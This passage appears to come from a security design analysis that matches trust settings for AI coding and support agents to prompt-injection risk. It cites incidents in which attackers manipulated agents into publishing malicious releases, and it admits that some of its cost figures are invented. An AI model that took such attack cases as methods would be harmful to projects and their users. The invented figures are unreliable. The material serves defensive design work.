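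| Draft code for review | approved, with endorsements or a restricted reader | No secrets; a person reviews every change | The PyTorch typo case; Jacob and colleagues' 180 bug reports |
| Publish releases | merged | A second person approves changes to the main branch and each release | The Cline and keyv incidents |

The evidence is strongest for the release setting, because attackers published malicious or unauthorized versions in both incidents. The keyv attack also supports requiring the second person. For drafting code, the PyTorch case is a reason to ask for more than "unapproved", but the argument for endorsements rests on the invented costs above. A project with nobody to check the removed comments would do better with a restricted reader.

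For an agent that answers questions, the choice of "none" depends mostly on what the agent needs to read. It is reasonable only while the agent has nothing private to reveal. If the agent later gets access to customer records to answer billing questions, the damage from an attack could rise from a few hundred dollars to millions. The project should then move billing questions to a separate agent that reads only the customer's own messages and records, and keep the public agent without access to customer records.
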